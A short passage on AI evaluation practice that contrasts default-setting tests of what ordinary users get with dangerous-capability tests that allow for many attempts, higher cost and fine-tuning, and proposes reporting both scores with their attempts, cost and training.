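A test like Scale's, with default settings and no special instructions, is the best guide to what ordinary users will get from a model. Tests for dangerous abilities need to account for a determined person, who may try hundreds of times and pay 80 times as much per answer. If the model's weights are public, that person can also fine-tune it, and whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it makes little difference to the risk. If the company keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning, a score that depends on fine-tuning may overstate the danger. Evaluators can serve both purposes by reporting the default score and the best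 score, along with the number of attempts, the cost and any training behind the best score.
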